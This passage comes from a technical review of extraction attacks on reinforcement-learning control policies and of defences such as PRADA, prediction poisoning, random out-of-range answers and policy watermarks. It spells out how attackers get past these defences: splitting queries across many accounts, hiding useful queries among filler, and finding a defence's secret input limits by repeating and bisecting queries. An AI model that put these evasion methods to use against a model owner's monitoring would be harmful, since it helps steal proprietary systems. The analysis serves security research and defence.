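This crude description was enough for an attacker who had the victim's true means and standard deviations. Plain supervised learning on queries drawn from that distribution could steal the policies, and moderate errors in the numbers did little harm to the attack. The only protection policies like these have against an attacker who can query them freely is that the attacker does not know two numbers per input. The Hugging Face pages with the Hopper recordings list exactly these numbers. A manual that gives each sensor's normal operating values, or a minute of logged data, would provide much the same information without a search.

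An attacker without such hints depends on the first guess, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far off it can be before the attack fails. Each update sets the new mean to an average of states the attacker has already tried, so the mean can never move outside their range. Among 100,000 draws from a normal distribution, the most extreme are a little over four standard deviations from the mean. For example, a controller's pressure sensor might read about 101,000 pascals in normal operation. A search that starts from a standard normal distribution would first try pressures from about −4 to 4 pascals, all of them practically a vacuum. It would move in the right direction only if the victim were noticeably harder to imitate at 4 pascals than at 0, and there is no obvious reason why it would be.

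The rule for discarding extreme actions could make this worse. If the inputs are so far from the real range that every action has a component at exactly −1 or 1, no pairs are left to train the discriminator on. The attacker would at least notice, and could try another starting guess, such as a standard deviation of 1,000. But each input may need its own scale, and a dozen inputs with several possible scales each give too many combinations to try.

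The accuracy of the attacker's default guess about the input range depends heavily on where queries enter the operator's system. Many control policies receive inputs that a separate program has rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If queries enter after this rescaling, the default guess is almost exactly right, whatever the machine's sensors measure. If they enter before it, the attacker has to guess the range in raw units. The MuJoCo tasks fall in between, because their inputs are in raw units but happen to be mostly small numbers.

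Zhuang and colleagues expect the attack to work on policies trained with other algorithms, because it does not use the training algorithm, but they say its performance may vary and needs testing. They also suggest trying it on other models that take lists of features with unknown ranges. They test a defence that answers out-of-range queries with random actions.

### Replications and later attacks

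No one appears to have published an independent replication of Stealthy Imitation in 2025 or 2026, or a new attack on policies that works without either the environment or the input range. Zhuang's dissertation repeats the original experiments with the same results. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the attack but adds no tests. The evidence for environment-free extraction therefore comes from one research group's experiments on six simulated tasks, and in three of those the search started from the victim's own statistics.

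The most informative replication would multiply each Hopper input by a different constant, say between 0.001 and 1,000, and adjust the victim's first layer to compensate. This change of units would leave the physics and the victim's behaviour as they were. It would also remove the default guess's advantage in Hopper and show whether the search can find a separate scale for each input.

Recent attackers who need a surrogate have usually taken their states from the running system instead, as in the imitation baseline of Andam and colleagues. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) describes an attack on a policy that sets the lights at a junction using reported queues. The attacker sees and falsifies only the reports from one approach road. Before the attack, the attacker logs those reports with the signal phase the controller chose each time,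 and trains a surrogate on the pairs, with the inputs from the other roads set to zero. During the attack, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to work out how to change the reported queues so that the controller is more likely to choose a different phase.

This attacker has no access to the controller's weights, gradients or rewards, and sees less of each state than the attacker in Stealthy Imitation, who sets every input. But the logged states are ones the victim receives in normal traffic, and the attacker can read their range and frequency from the log.

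## Tests of detecting extraction from the queries

Whoever hosts a model can inspect the queries that reach it. Researchers have tested whether these queries are enough to detect the extraction of decision trees, image classifiers and chat models, but apparently no one has tested this for policies.

### PRADA

The best-known detector is *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), which measures how far apart a client's queries are, not what any single query looks like. Distances between random points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed, and Juuti and colleagues expected the same of ordinary queries. But an attacker who makes new images by altering old ones with a fixed step keeps producing the same few distances.

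For each client, the detector works as follows:

1. Classify the new image and look up the stored images from this client with the same predicted class.
2. Record the distance from the new image to the nearest of them.
3. Store the new image only if this distance exceeds a threshold, which saves memory. The threshold is the mean of the distances for the stored images minus one standard deviation.
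4. After more than 100 distances, drop any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic $W$ for the rest.
5. Raise an alarm if $W$ is below a limit $\delta$.

For $n$ distances sorted from smallest, $d_{(1)}$, to largest, $d_{(n)}$, with mean $\bar d$,

$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\,d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

The constants $a_i$ reflect the spacing expected of normally distributed values, and $W$ is near 1 when the distances have that spacing. With five distances, the constants are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. Suppose an ordinary client's distances are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The sum in the numerator is $0.665\times4+0.241\times2=3.14$, and $W=3.14^2/10=0.99$. Now suppose an attacker sends one new image at a distance of 10 and four altered copies at a distance of 2 each. Then $W=(0.665\times8)^2/51.2=0.55$, which would raise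 an alarm if the limit were 0.96 because $W$ is below it.

Juuti and colleagues protected two classifiers, one of handwritten digits and one of German traffic signs. They ran the Tramèr and Papernot attacks and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. T-RND alters images in several directions with a large step. They tried COLOR only on traffic signs. The table gives the number of queries each attack made before the alarm. A stretch of 50 ordinary queries counts as a false alarm if it triggers at least one alarm.

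| Victim and limit $\delta$ | False alarms | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | – |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without photo sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Papernot's attack started with 100 real digits or 430 real signs, so PRADA detected it within 20 altered images. Tramèr's attack first sent 5,000 random images, and PRADA detected it only when it began to search for class boundaries.

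T-RND went undetected at the two lower limits because its steps happened to produce distances like those between real traffic signs. A limit of 0.94 detected it, but the false-alarm figure for that limit excludes the most difficult ordinary client. This client simulates a car that sends 30 photographs in a row of each road sign it approaches. Photographs of the same sign lie close together and those of different signs lie far apart, so the distances are not normally distributed, and the client set off many false alarms at 0.94.

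### Measuring what a client could have learned

A year earlier, *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) had proposed a monitor that estimates how much of a decision tree a client could already have copied. In one version, the monitor trains its own tree on the client's queries and the victim's answers, then measures how much this tree reduces uncertainty about the classes in a validation set, as a percentage of the reduction the victim achieves. The other version records the lowest and highest value of each input that the client has sent to each branch, and computes how much of the input space these ranges cover.

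The monitor can also pool queries from several clients. Kesarwani and colleagues simulated ten attackers who each made 1,000 queries. The coverage method gave a status of 28% for a single attacker, 51% for three who shared their answers and 69% for five. The monitor doesn't establish intent. Juuti and colleagues objected that an honest client may also explore much of the input space, and that nobody had measured the false alarms.

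### Natural images and adaptive attackers

PRADA looks for altered images, but an attacker using Knockoff Nets sends ordinary photographs. *D-ADD* tests PRADA with a detection threshold that let 95% of ordinary queries through. PRADA missed 95.5% of the CIFAR-100 images sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 17.6% of the indoor scenes sent to a flower classifier.

Photographs of the wrong subject are easier to recognise by their content. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* trained a filter on the victim's images and 90,000 pictures from ImageNet. For four of five victims, the filter caught 93% to 99% of the attacker's pictures and accepted the same share of ordinary ones. Results were almost the same when the attacker used OpenImages, which the filter had not seen. For the fifth victim, a classifier of everyday objects, it caught only 63% and accepted 56% of ordinary pictures, because ImageNet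 contains similar objects. The filter cannot separate the attacker's pictures from ordinary ones if they resemble the victim's training data. The defender then has to treat every query alike, as *MISLEADER* (2025) points out.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with language models. Two detectors recognised an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but questions drawn from a fixed pool of existing prompts were largely indistinguishable from normal use.

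Attackers who know how the detector works can also hide their queries among filler. Juuti and colleagues estimated that evading PRADA this way would take three to ten extra queries for each useful one. This is a lower bound because they inserted suitable distances into the calculation without producing the images. Several simple ways of producing them failed. Later detectors that monitor each user have done better in their designers' tests. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) reports that its detector either stopped two kinds of adaptive attacker or made them send more harmless queries. *HODA* (2021) reports much better detection than that detector or PRADA against four attacks, with 10,000 simulated users on each side.

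### Queries from many accounts

Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts can defeat PRADA. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FlowGuard* with 200 generated images per attack. PRADA detected 83% to 84% of the images when one client sent them all. It could detect none when 100 clients sent two each, because it needs more than 100 distances per client.

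FlowGuard, by Schwarzer and colleagues, uses a trained model to estimate how probable each query is under the victim's normal data, and blocks improbable queries. Because it judges each query separately, spreading queries across accounts does not affect detection. It caught 96.5% of the images from MAZE and all those from a second data-free attack, but it also blocked 17% of ordinary images. Although the paper is about intrusion detection in energy networks, the experiment used CIFAR-10, with one run per condition, and did not test an attacker who tried to make the images look probable.

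The other approach is to examine accounts together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a test that compares a window of traffic with a sample of ordinary queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) searched real chat traffic for groups of accounts whose topics deviate from the usual ones in the same direction. The simulated attacker used 50 accounts, none busier than a typical user. Monitoring accounts individually caught almost nothing, while the group monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. When the attacker mixed in natural prompts, the best version caught 50% to 96%.

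These attackers controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each window. When attackers controlled 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined a reliable false-alarm rate with useful detection. An honest customer who ran a standard set of test questions from a few accounts set off one of the detectors in about 80% of weeks, as often as an actual extraction campaign did.

The table gives the best results from 2025 and 2026. *Model-Guardian* (2025) contains a detector for generated images. D-ADD takes the features that the classifier computes from an account's latest 16 or 32 queries and compares their average and spread with those of the training data.

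| Detector | What the attacker sent | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ADD | Photographs from other collections | 94–100% of queries | 5% of queries |
| Model-Guardian | Generated images | 97–98% average accuracy | Included in the accuracy |
| FlowGuard | Generated images | 96.5–100% of queries | 17% of queries |
| Khilar | Prompts from public datasets, over 50 accounts | 86–100% of weeks | About 2% of weeks |

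All four detection methods depend on the attacker's queries differing from ordinary ones. The D-ADD paper states this as an assumption, and also assumes that an attacker has very few inputs that resemble the training data.

### Attackers who watch normal operation

Without an experiment on policies, we can only reason about how these detection methods would apply to them. A policy that outputs torques predicts no class, so PRADA would have to compare each state with all the client's earlier ones. It would also need to rescale the inputs, or the angular velocity of Hopper's foot would dominate every distance between states.

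Even then, PRADA could raise an alarm over an honest robot querying a policy and miss an attacker who draws states at random. A robot that sends 125 states per second sends long runs of similar ones, much like the car approaching a road sign. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, PRADA raised no alarm over random images.

Chen and colleagues argue that analysing queries cannot stop their attack, because the attacker uses only normal states and observes the actions. Khilar states a result for groups of accounts that makes this argument precise. Suppose some honest clients produce traffic with the same statistics as the attacker's in a share $\pi$ of weeks. A detector with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ can then catch the attacker in at most a share $\alpha/\pi$ of weeks. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\pi = 50\%$, the limit is 2%. If some honest clients run the policy as the attacker does every week,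 $\pi$ is 1, and the detector catches the attacker no more often than it raises false alarms.

Queries seem unlikely to reveal an attacker who only watches the victim. Training the surrogate in a simulator sends nothing to the victim, and if the policy runs on board a robot, its developer may never see the queries. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, a defence that recognises the query patterns of imitation learning, but their own attacker would leave few such patterns, except perhaps an unusual number of restarted episodes.

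### Attackers who invent states

The argument does not apply to an attacker who makes up states. Stealthy Imitation's first queries on Hopper are spread so widely that nearly all of them describe a robot that has already fallen. Checking the torso's height and angle would flag these queries. Using extra accounts would not help the attacker, because the check applies to each query separately.

A comparison like D-ADD's should also work on such queries. It uses the Fréchet distance, which for a single normally distributed input is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. In the recordings of a strong Hopper policy, the torso angle has a mean of −0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.045. In units of that standard deviation, the attacker's first queries differ from these recordings by 2.4 in the mean and 21.2 in the standard deviation, which gives a distance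 of $2.4^2+21.2^2\approx455$. The distance for the weaker policy's recordings is only about 0.5, so an honest robot that moves somewhat differently would be easy to distinguish from the attacker.

Detection gets harder as the attacker's queries get closer to the victim's states, or if the attacker knows the means and spreads of those states from the start. But the queries still arrive in random order. Two independent draws from the strong policy's range of torso heights typically differ by about 23 centimetres, and a robot would have to move at 28 metres per second to cover that distance in one time step. An operator who knows which queries come from the same robot could notice such jumps, unless the attacker has a simulator that produces believable sequences.

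An attacker using DAgger sends believable sequences of states, because the states come from running the surrogate in the environment. However, each next state results from the surrogate's action rather than the action the victim returned. An operator with a good model of the machine could look for this mismatch. But the mismatch would shrink as the surrogate improved, and it would also appear in the queries of an honest client whose safety system sometimes overrides the policy.

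False alarms matter more for a controller than for a photo service. At Hopper's control rate, FlowGuard's 17% false alarm rate would mean about 21 false alarms per second. Judging longer windows would reduce them, but successive states are so similar that a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs. Normal operation also changes as machines wear or carry different loads. In Khilar's chat traffic, limits set once, using early weeks, were meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks but gave them in 12% of later weeks.

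## Tests of altering the answers or marking the policy

An owner who cannot recognise an attacker's queries can still alter the model's answers to make them less useful as training data, or mark the model to make a copy recognisable later. Researchers have tested both defences on classifiers and, less often, on policies.

### Prediction poisoning

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes a defence for image classifiers that alters the returned probabilities to misdirect the training of an attacker's surrogate as much as possible, within a limit on the distortion. The defence exploits the fact that customers mostly want the top label, while an attacker trains the surrogate on all the probabilities.

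Let $y$ be the victim's true probabilities and $\tilde y$ the ones it returns. A surrogate that minimises the cross-entropy moves its weights in the direction $G^T\tilde y$, where row $k$ of $G$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the surrogate's probability for class $k$. With honest answers the direction would be $G^T y$. The defence chooses $\tilde y$ to solve

$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\left\lVert\frac{G^{T}\tilde y}{\lVert G^{T}\tilde y\rVert_2}-\frac{G^{T}y}{\lVert G^{T}y\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert y-\tilde y\rVert_1\le\epsilon$$

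The returned values must also be valid probabilities. The quantity to maximise equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The limit $\epsilon$ can range from 0 to 2, and a limit of 1 lets the defender move half the total probability from one class to another.

The defender cannot see the surrogate, so it computes $G$ with a stand-in network. A stand-in with fixed random weights worked best. To find $\tilde y$, the defence compares the answers that put all the probability on a single class and picks the one that turns the direction furthest. It then shifts the true answer towards that one as far as the limit allows.

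Suppose the victim gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The stand-in has two weights and currently rates all classes equally, and the rows of $G$ are $(2,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The honest direction is then

$$0.7\,(2,0)+0.2\,(-1,1)+0.1\,(-1,-1)=(1.1,\,0.1)$$

Putting all the probability on the first class would turn the training direction by 5°, on the second by 130° and on the third by 140°, so the defence shifts the answer towards the third. With $\epsilon=0.6$ it can move the answer a third of the way, and it returns 0.47, 0.13 and 0.40. This turns the training direction by 39°, and the first class still has the highest probability. With $\epsilon=0.9$ it moves the answer halfway and returns 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55. The direction turns by 89°, which makes the answer almost useless for training, but the customer now gets a different label.

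Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against Knockoff Nets with random sampling, Papernot's attack and two variants of it by Juuti and colleagues. Each attacker had 50,000 queries. These are some of the results, as percentage accuracy on the victim's test images:

| Victim's task | Attack | Surrogate, no defence | Surrogate, poisoned answers | Loss in victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
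| Digits | Knockoff Nets | 99.1 | 69.8 | Under 1 point |
| Digits | Variant of Papernot's attack | 87.3 | 35.7 | Under 1 point |
| Birds | Knockoff Nets | 65.1 | 41.9 | 2 points |

For birds, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 0.81 to about 0.53 times the victim's. Untargeted random noise was a much weaker defense. Using noise to push a surrogate's accuracy below 70% also removed a large part of the victim's accuracy, while doing so with poisoning reduced it by only about 1%.

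Accuracy understates the harm to honest users because the defense distorts the probabilities far more than the labels. When the victim is completely certain of its top class, no alteration within a limit below 1 can change the label, which helps explain why accuracy falls so little. On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues consider limits of 0.95 to 0.99 reasonable, so an answer may move almost half of its probability to other classes. Such probabilities would be a poor guide for a customer who uses them to decide when to ask a human.

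At a limit of about 1, the defence slows the surrogate's training but does not reverse it. In an experiment where the defender knew the surrogate's exact weights, the defence turned the training direction by 25° on average. The average turn exceeded 90°, making the surrogate worse with training, only at a limit of 2, where the defender could return any answer. Orekondy and colleagues estimate that poisoning makes an attacker's queries 10 to 100 times less efficient, so an attacker with a much larger budget might partly make up for the defence's effect.

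### Attackers who keep only the label

Orekondy and colleagues found that the attacker's best countermeasure is to discard the probabilities and train on the top label alone. Against a version of the defence that never changes the top label, this attacker recovered up to all of the surrogate's original accuracy. The version in the table can change the top label, and it still reduced the labels-only attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine percentage points. Sending the same image several times did not help the attacker, presumably because the stand-in network is fixed and the distortion is the same each time.

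Later attacks are designed to need only labels. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) erases parts of its query images to get more information from each label, and reports that it can evade prediction poisoning on CIFAR-10. In one test setting, the defended and undefended victims had the same accuracy, 91.56%, so the defence cannot have changed many labels on ordinary images. The tests also include adaptive misinformation, a defence that gives wrong predictions for inputs unlike the training data and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged.

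It is uncertain how well prediction poisoning would work against attacks from 2025 and 2026. Stealix generates images close to the victim's training data, and the victim is likely to be confident about them. If the defence can alter predictions only slightly, the label then stays the same, so an attacker who trained on labels alone would probably lose little. MISLEADER, a defence from 2025, accounts for attackers whose images resemble the training data. Comparisons between defences have been scarce, and Oliynyk and colleagues knew of no comprehensive one when they wrote their survey.

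### An altered action is still an action

The defender of a classifier can distort the lower-ranked probabilities without changing the label. A policy that returns torques has no equivalent outputs to distort, because the customer's robot carries out the same numbers that the attacker trains on. Chen and colleagues argue for a similar reason that altering predictions would hardly stop their attack.

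The owner could shift every torque by a small amount that depends on the state, but a good surrogate will learn the shifted policy. If that policy works well enough for paying customers, a copy of it will also work well enough for an attacker.

Random noise is also a poor defence against behavioural cloning. A surrogate trained with a squared error learns the average answer, so the noise cancels out with enough queries. The customer's robot has to carry out each noisy torque, so the attacker ends up with a smoother policy than the customer. Noise in the executed actions can also help cloning by making the recorded states more varied, although noise would disrupt gradient estimates like DFME's.

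Chen and colleagues still suggest making the policy's behaviour more random as one possible defence. They acknowledge that this trades off against usefulness and leave the testing to later work.

### Constrained randomisation

Behzadan and Hsu propose randomising actions only where this does little harm to performance. Their method, constrained randomisation of policy, uses estimated action values $Q(s,a)$, like those of a DQN. At each step the policy finds the best action $a$, collects every other action $a'$ that is nearly as good, and picks one of them at random.

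The text says that the allowed actions should keep the total loss below a tolerable maximum $\Omega_{\max}$. The printed algorithm, however, admits $a'$ when

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\ge\Omega_{\max}$$

This inequality appears reversed. In a calm Cart-Pole state with values of 40.0 for left and 39.6 for right, either push would do, but with $\Omega_{\max}=1$ the printed rule allows only left. In a state where pushing right would drop the pole, with values of 40 for left and 2 for right, the printed rule allows both, so it would randomise where a mistake is fatal. With $\le$ the rule matches the text.

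Even then, the limit applies to the loss at each step, although the paper describes it as a bound on the total. In a 500-step Cart-Pole episode, a limit of 1 per step permits a total loss of up to 500, the entire reward. Guaranteeing a total loss of no more than 25 would require a limit of 0.05, and few states may have two actions that close in value. The method also compares a finite list of actions, so it would need modification to protect a policy for Hopper, where actions are continuous.

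Behzadan and Hsu did not test the proposal, and they note that setting the limit would first require a model of how an imitator's accuracy depends on the number of observations. The defence would probably hinder reconnaissance more than theft. The attacker could not predict the victim's next action in calm states, but a surrogate that learned to act randomly in those states would lose as little performance as the victim does. In dangerous states, the victim would still show the attacker the right action every time. The attacker would mainly need more recordings, since the theoretical bounds on imitation error shrink more slowly with added data when the victim acts randomly.

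### Random actions outside the input range

Researchers have tested only one of these alterations on policies, a defence that Zhuang and colleagues built against their own attack, Stealthy Imitation. It uses the input range, which the owner knows and the attacker does not. The defence records the lowest and highest value of each input during training. If a query falls outside these limits, the victim returns an action chosen uniformly at random from all possible ones. Zhuang and colleagues advise against ignoring such queries, because that would reveal the range.

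They repeated the attack with 50 million queries on each task:

| Task | Change in divergence, no defence | Change in divergence, with defence | Return ratio, no defence | Return ratio, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −83% | +6% | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D | −83% | +7% | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | −75% | +9% | 47% | 4% |

With the defence on, the search moved slightly away from the victim's states. The Hopper surrogate scored below 6%, the score of a surrogate that had made no queries.

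The defence works so well because it reverses the signal that guides the search. Stealthy Imitation assumes that the victim is hardest to imitate near the states it normally visits. The defence returns random actions in invalid regions, and these are the hardest to imitate, so those regions now look like the victim's normal states. In Hopper, nearly all of the first queries would get random answers.

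The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence or react to it. The tests also left out honest clients whose machines stray outside the range. A robot that has just been hit, or has a failing sensor, may report a value never seen in training. A random torque at that moment could do damage, and most operators would prefer a controlled stop. Zhuang and colleagues say that the defence does not reduce the victim's usefulness because valid queries still get correct answers, but this reasoning does not cover honest queries from outside the range.

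### Repeating a query

An attacker could detect the random answers by sending the same state twice. The victim in these experiments returns its mean action for a valid state, so both answers would be the same. It returns a new random action each time for an invalid state, so if the answers differ, the state is out of range.

This test reveals what the defence is meant to hide. Once the attacker has one valid state, they can move a single input up or down and repeat the test, halving the interval each time. Ten halvings locate a limit to about a thousandth of the starting interval. Hopper has 22 limits, so finding the whole range would take about $22\times10\times2=440$ queries, a negligible part of a budget of 50 million.

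An attacker can easily find a first valid state in Hopper, where up to 4% of draws from the default guess describe an upright robot. This may be impossible for a controller with an unfamiliar scale, where the attacker would learn only that every guess was wrong. The defence is therefore most secure on the machines where Stealthy Imitation was already least likely to work.

An attacker who knows the limits still doesn't know the state distribution, because training includes many clumsy episodes that a finished policy never repeats. But the attacker could restart the search inside the limits, where the victim's answers are unaltered. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the 98% this would recover.

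Zhuang and colleagues foresee that an attacker might analyse the variance of the outputs. They suggest, but did not test, moving each invalid query to a random or fixed point inside the range and returning the victim's action there. If the defence picks a new random point each time, repeated queries still get different answers. If it always uses the same fixed point, all invalid queries get the same action, which is just as conspicuous. A secret rule that always assigns the same query to the same point would give consistent answers to repeated queries, but two almost identical queries could get very different torques, whereas a trained policy usually responds smoothly. A convincing decoy would also have to respond smoothly, for instance a second policy trained to give plausible wrong answers.

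### Attackers who send only valid states

An attacker who stays within the range never triggers the defence. The attackers in Behzadan and Hsu and in Chen and colleagues record the victim in normal operation, where every state is valid and the victim must answer correctly or the machine fails. An attacker using DAgger sends states from a simulator. Most of these would lie within limits that include states from the victim's early training, when it fell over as often as the surrogate does.

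Even an attacker who invents states can avoid a check for values outside the training range if they know the means and standard deviations of the victim's states. Zhuang and colleagues showed that queries drawn from these statistics are enough to steal the policies, and few such queries fall outside that range. A stricter check could model the inputs jointly and reject impossible combinations, but it would raise more false alarms for legitimate machines.

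### Watermarks that respond to secret states

A watermark lets an owner show that a suspicious policy came from theirs, though it doesn't prevent copying. *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) contains the first watermark for policies. Behzadan and Hsu train the policy on the real task and on a second, artificial environment, whose states have the right number of inputs but can't occur in the real task.

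Their example is Cart-Pole, which limits the cart's position to between −4.8 and 4.8 and the pole's angle to 24 degrees either way. The four secret states put the cart at −5 or 5 and the pole at −25 or 25 degrees, with both velocities at zero. The policy has to push right, left, right and left in these states, in that order. Each correct push earns 1 and leads to the next state, and the fourth leads back to the first. A wrong push loses 1 and ends the episode. During training, every tenth switch between episodes sends the policy to the secret environment for one episode.

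The marked DQN policy scored the full 500 in both Cart-Pole and the secret environment, averaged over 100 episodes. Three unmarked policies also scored 500 in Cart-Pole, but only 1.4, 2.8 and 2.4 in the secret environment. The owner checks a suspect policy by running it in the secret environment and looking at the score.

However, four states with two possible actions each are weak evidence of ownership. A deterministic policy can answer them in only 16 ways, so one that answered arbitrarily would match the mark one time in 16. The chosen pattern makes an accidental match less likely because it always pushes the cart away from the side the pole leans toward, which is the opposite of normal balancing. Using twenty independent states would reduce the chance of an arbitrary match to below one in a million, but Behzadan and Hsu point out that more complex sequences make training more demanding.

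The mark's designers assumed that a thief would take the stored network, and explicitly set imitation aside. Chen and colleagues tested the mark against imitation. They trained marked Cart-Pole policies with A2C, PPO and DQN, three for each algorithm, until the policies scored about 195 out of 200 in the secret environment. They then copied the policies with their extraction attack and ran the copies in both environments. In normal Cart-Pole, the copies performed the same as the originals. In the secret environment, the copies behaved quite differently and lost the reward that identifies the mark, for all three algorithms.

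The test is small, but the result is expected. The attacker's recordings contain no secret states, so the surrogate never learns the victim's actions in them. It extrapolates from normal balancing and, in this test, outputs the wrong push. The attacker can therefore remove the watermark without knowing it exists. The same reasoning applies to any mark that appears only in states the victim never encounters in operation.

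Such a mark also conflicts with returning random actions for out-of-range states. The mark's secret states are deliberately out of range, so a host using both methods would hide its own mark unless it exempted those states.

### Marks in normal behaviour

A watermark can survive imitation only if it appears in the actions the attacker records. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) proposes Colored Noise Coherency, which it describes as robust and as preserving performance. The owner can look for the watermark in remote physical data, without access to the robot's software.

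*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an output mark that concentrates the random part of a policy's actions in a secret frequency band, which the owner then looks for in the robot's movements. In the paper's tests, an adversary could find the band by spectral analysis and remove the mark with a narrow filter, with little loss of performance. Imitation would probably remove the mark too, because a surrogate that learns the mean action has no noise to carry it, and one that draws independent noise at every step does not reproduce the mark's pattern across steps. The Hopper victim could not carry such a mark because it returns its mean action.

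Liu and colleagues hide their own mark earlier in the process. The robot models they study draw a vector of random numbers $z$ and turn it, with the camera images and an instruction, into a short run of actions. In some of these draws the owner replaces $z$ with

$$z'=\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z+\beta r$$

where $r$ is a vector generated from a secret key and $\beta$ sets the strength of the mark. With $\beta=0.6$, this is $0.8z+0.6r$, whose variance is $0.64+0.36=1$, the same as before. Anyone without the key sees ordinary noise. The owner records the suspect robot's actions, searches for the random numbers that would have produced them, and checks whether these correlate with $r$.

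With 16 recorded runs, this method identified the marked models every time in all four combinations of two models and two robot suites, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The detection rate stayed at or above 84% under moderate clipping, smoothing, jitter and delay, but aggressive smoothing or jitter brought it below 20% in one combination.

All these figures apply to a suspect who resells the owner's service and so still runs the owner's random-number step. When an attacker trains a new model on the recorded actions, the hidden mark does not carry over. A less hidden variant can, and it is the clearest published claim of a policy watermark that survives copying. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between resistance to such copying, how closely the marked noise matches ordinary noise, and the number of distinct keys. The first two conflict because a surrogate that learns the distribution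 of actions in each state can pick up the mark only if marking changes that distribution, and an attacker with unmarked behaviour for comparison may be able to detect the change.

*FLARE* (2023) fingerprints a policy without adding anything to it. It uses universal adversarial masks, which are fixed alterations that mislead a policy in many different states. If a suspect policy reacts to the owner's masks as the original does, that suggests it is a copy. These fingerprints are more likely than secret states to survive imitation, because the masks act on states from normal operation. In Behzadan and Hsu's experiments, fewer altered states transferred between surrogate and victim when recordings were scarce, so a poor copy might still escape detection. The owner also has to rule out coincidence, because Huang and colleagues found that altered images can mislead policies that never copied each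 other.

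## Deployed systems and the access they give

In most experiments on policies, the attacker gets exact states and actions, either by calling the victim as software or by reading a log. Many deployed systems give an outsider less information. The table compares four cases.

| System | Choosing inputs | Seeing raw states | Reading exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased robot | By staging situations, or by replacing the sensor signals | If the robot streams its sensor data | If the motor commands are readable inside the machine |
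| Vehicle seen from outside | Only by staging traffic situations | No, only estimates | No, only the resulting motion |
| Industrial controller on a network | If it accepts messages from strangers | If the traffic is unencrypted | If the traffic is unencrypted |
| Robot model served over an interface | Yes | Yes, the attacker supplies them | Yes, but perhaps rounded and without physical units |

### Robots, vehicles and industrial controllers

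A robot's buyer can run it as often as they like, much like the attacker in Chen and colleagues' work. Feeding it invented sensor readings is harder, because the buyer has to insert them between the sensors and the policy. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large general-purpose models, cites work on humanoid robots whose telemetry, Bluetooth set-up and update services can expose sensitive data about the robot's state. Such data could supply the states, but the buyer also needs the motor commands. Measuring how the joints move shows only the combined effect of the motor torques, gravity, friction and contact with the floor. A buyer who finds the network's file on the robot's computer has no reason to attempt extraction, but it makes sense if the file is encrypted or the policy runs on the maker's servers.

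An observer who follows a self-driving car has to approximate its sensor readings from another position and infer its actions from its motion. Suppose the observer measures the car's position 50 times a second, with a typical error of 1 cm. The observer can estimate acceleration as $(x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1})/\Delta^2$, but with $\Delta=0.02$ seconds, the estimate has a typical error of $\sqrt6\times0.01/0.02^2\approx61$ m/s², several times the deceleration of an emergency stop. Using positions one second apart reduces the error to about 0.02 m/s², but gives only an average acceleration over two seconds. A surrogate trained on such data might learn how much distance the car usually keeps, but little about how it responds to each state.

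A controller on a badly protected network can expose much more. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes messages between a robot's programs. Gong and colleagues describe a 2019 scan of the internet that found coordinating programs for ROS that anyone could reach, often without authentication. A stranger could list the data streams, identify the sensors and motors, read the streams and send control messages. The scan covered robotics research, so it provides little evidence of how often factories are this exposed.

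Anyone who can read such a sensor stream would not need the search in Stealthy Imitation. Encryption would hide the readings, though Gong and colleagues report that researchers have recognised robot movements from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Training a surrogate requires far more information than which movement a robot made.

### How long the queries take

At 50 queries a second, 5 million queries take about 28 hours. The table applies the same rate to several published attacks.

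| Attack | Steps or queries | Time at 50 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Hsu, Cart-Pole | 5,000 steps | 100 seconds |
| Behavioural cloning by Ho and Ermon, Hopper | About 25,000 steps, of which 1,250 were used | 8 minutes |
| Stealthy Imitation, Hopper, 97% return ratio | 5 million queries | 28 hours |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, Atari | Up to about 5.3 million steps | 29 hours |
| Stealthy Imitation, full budget | 50 million queries | 11.6 days |

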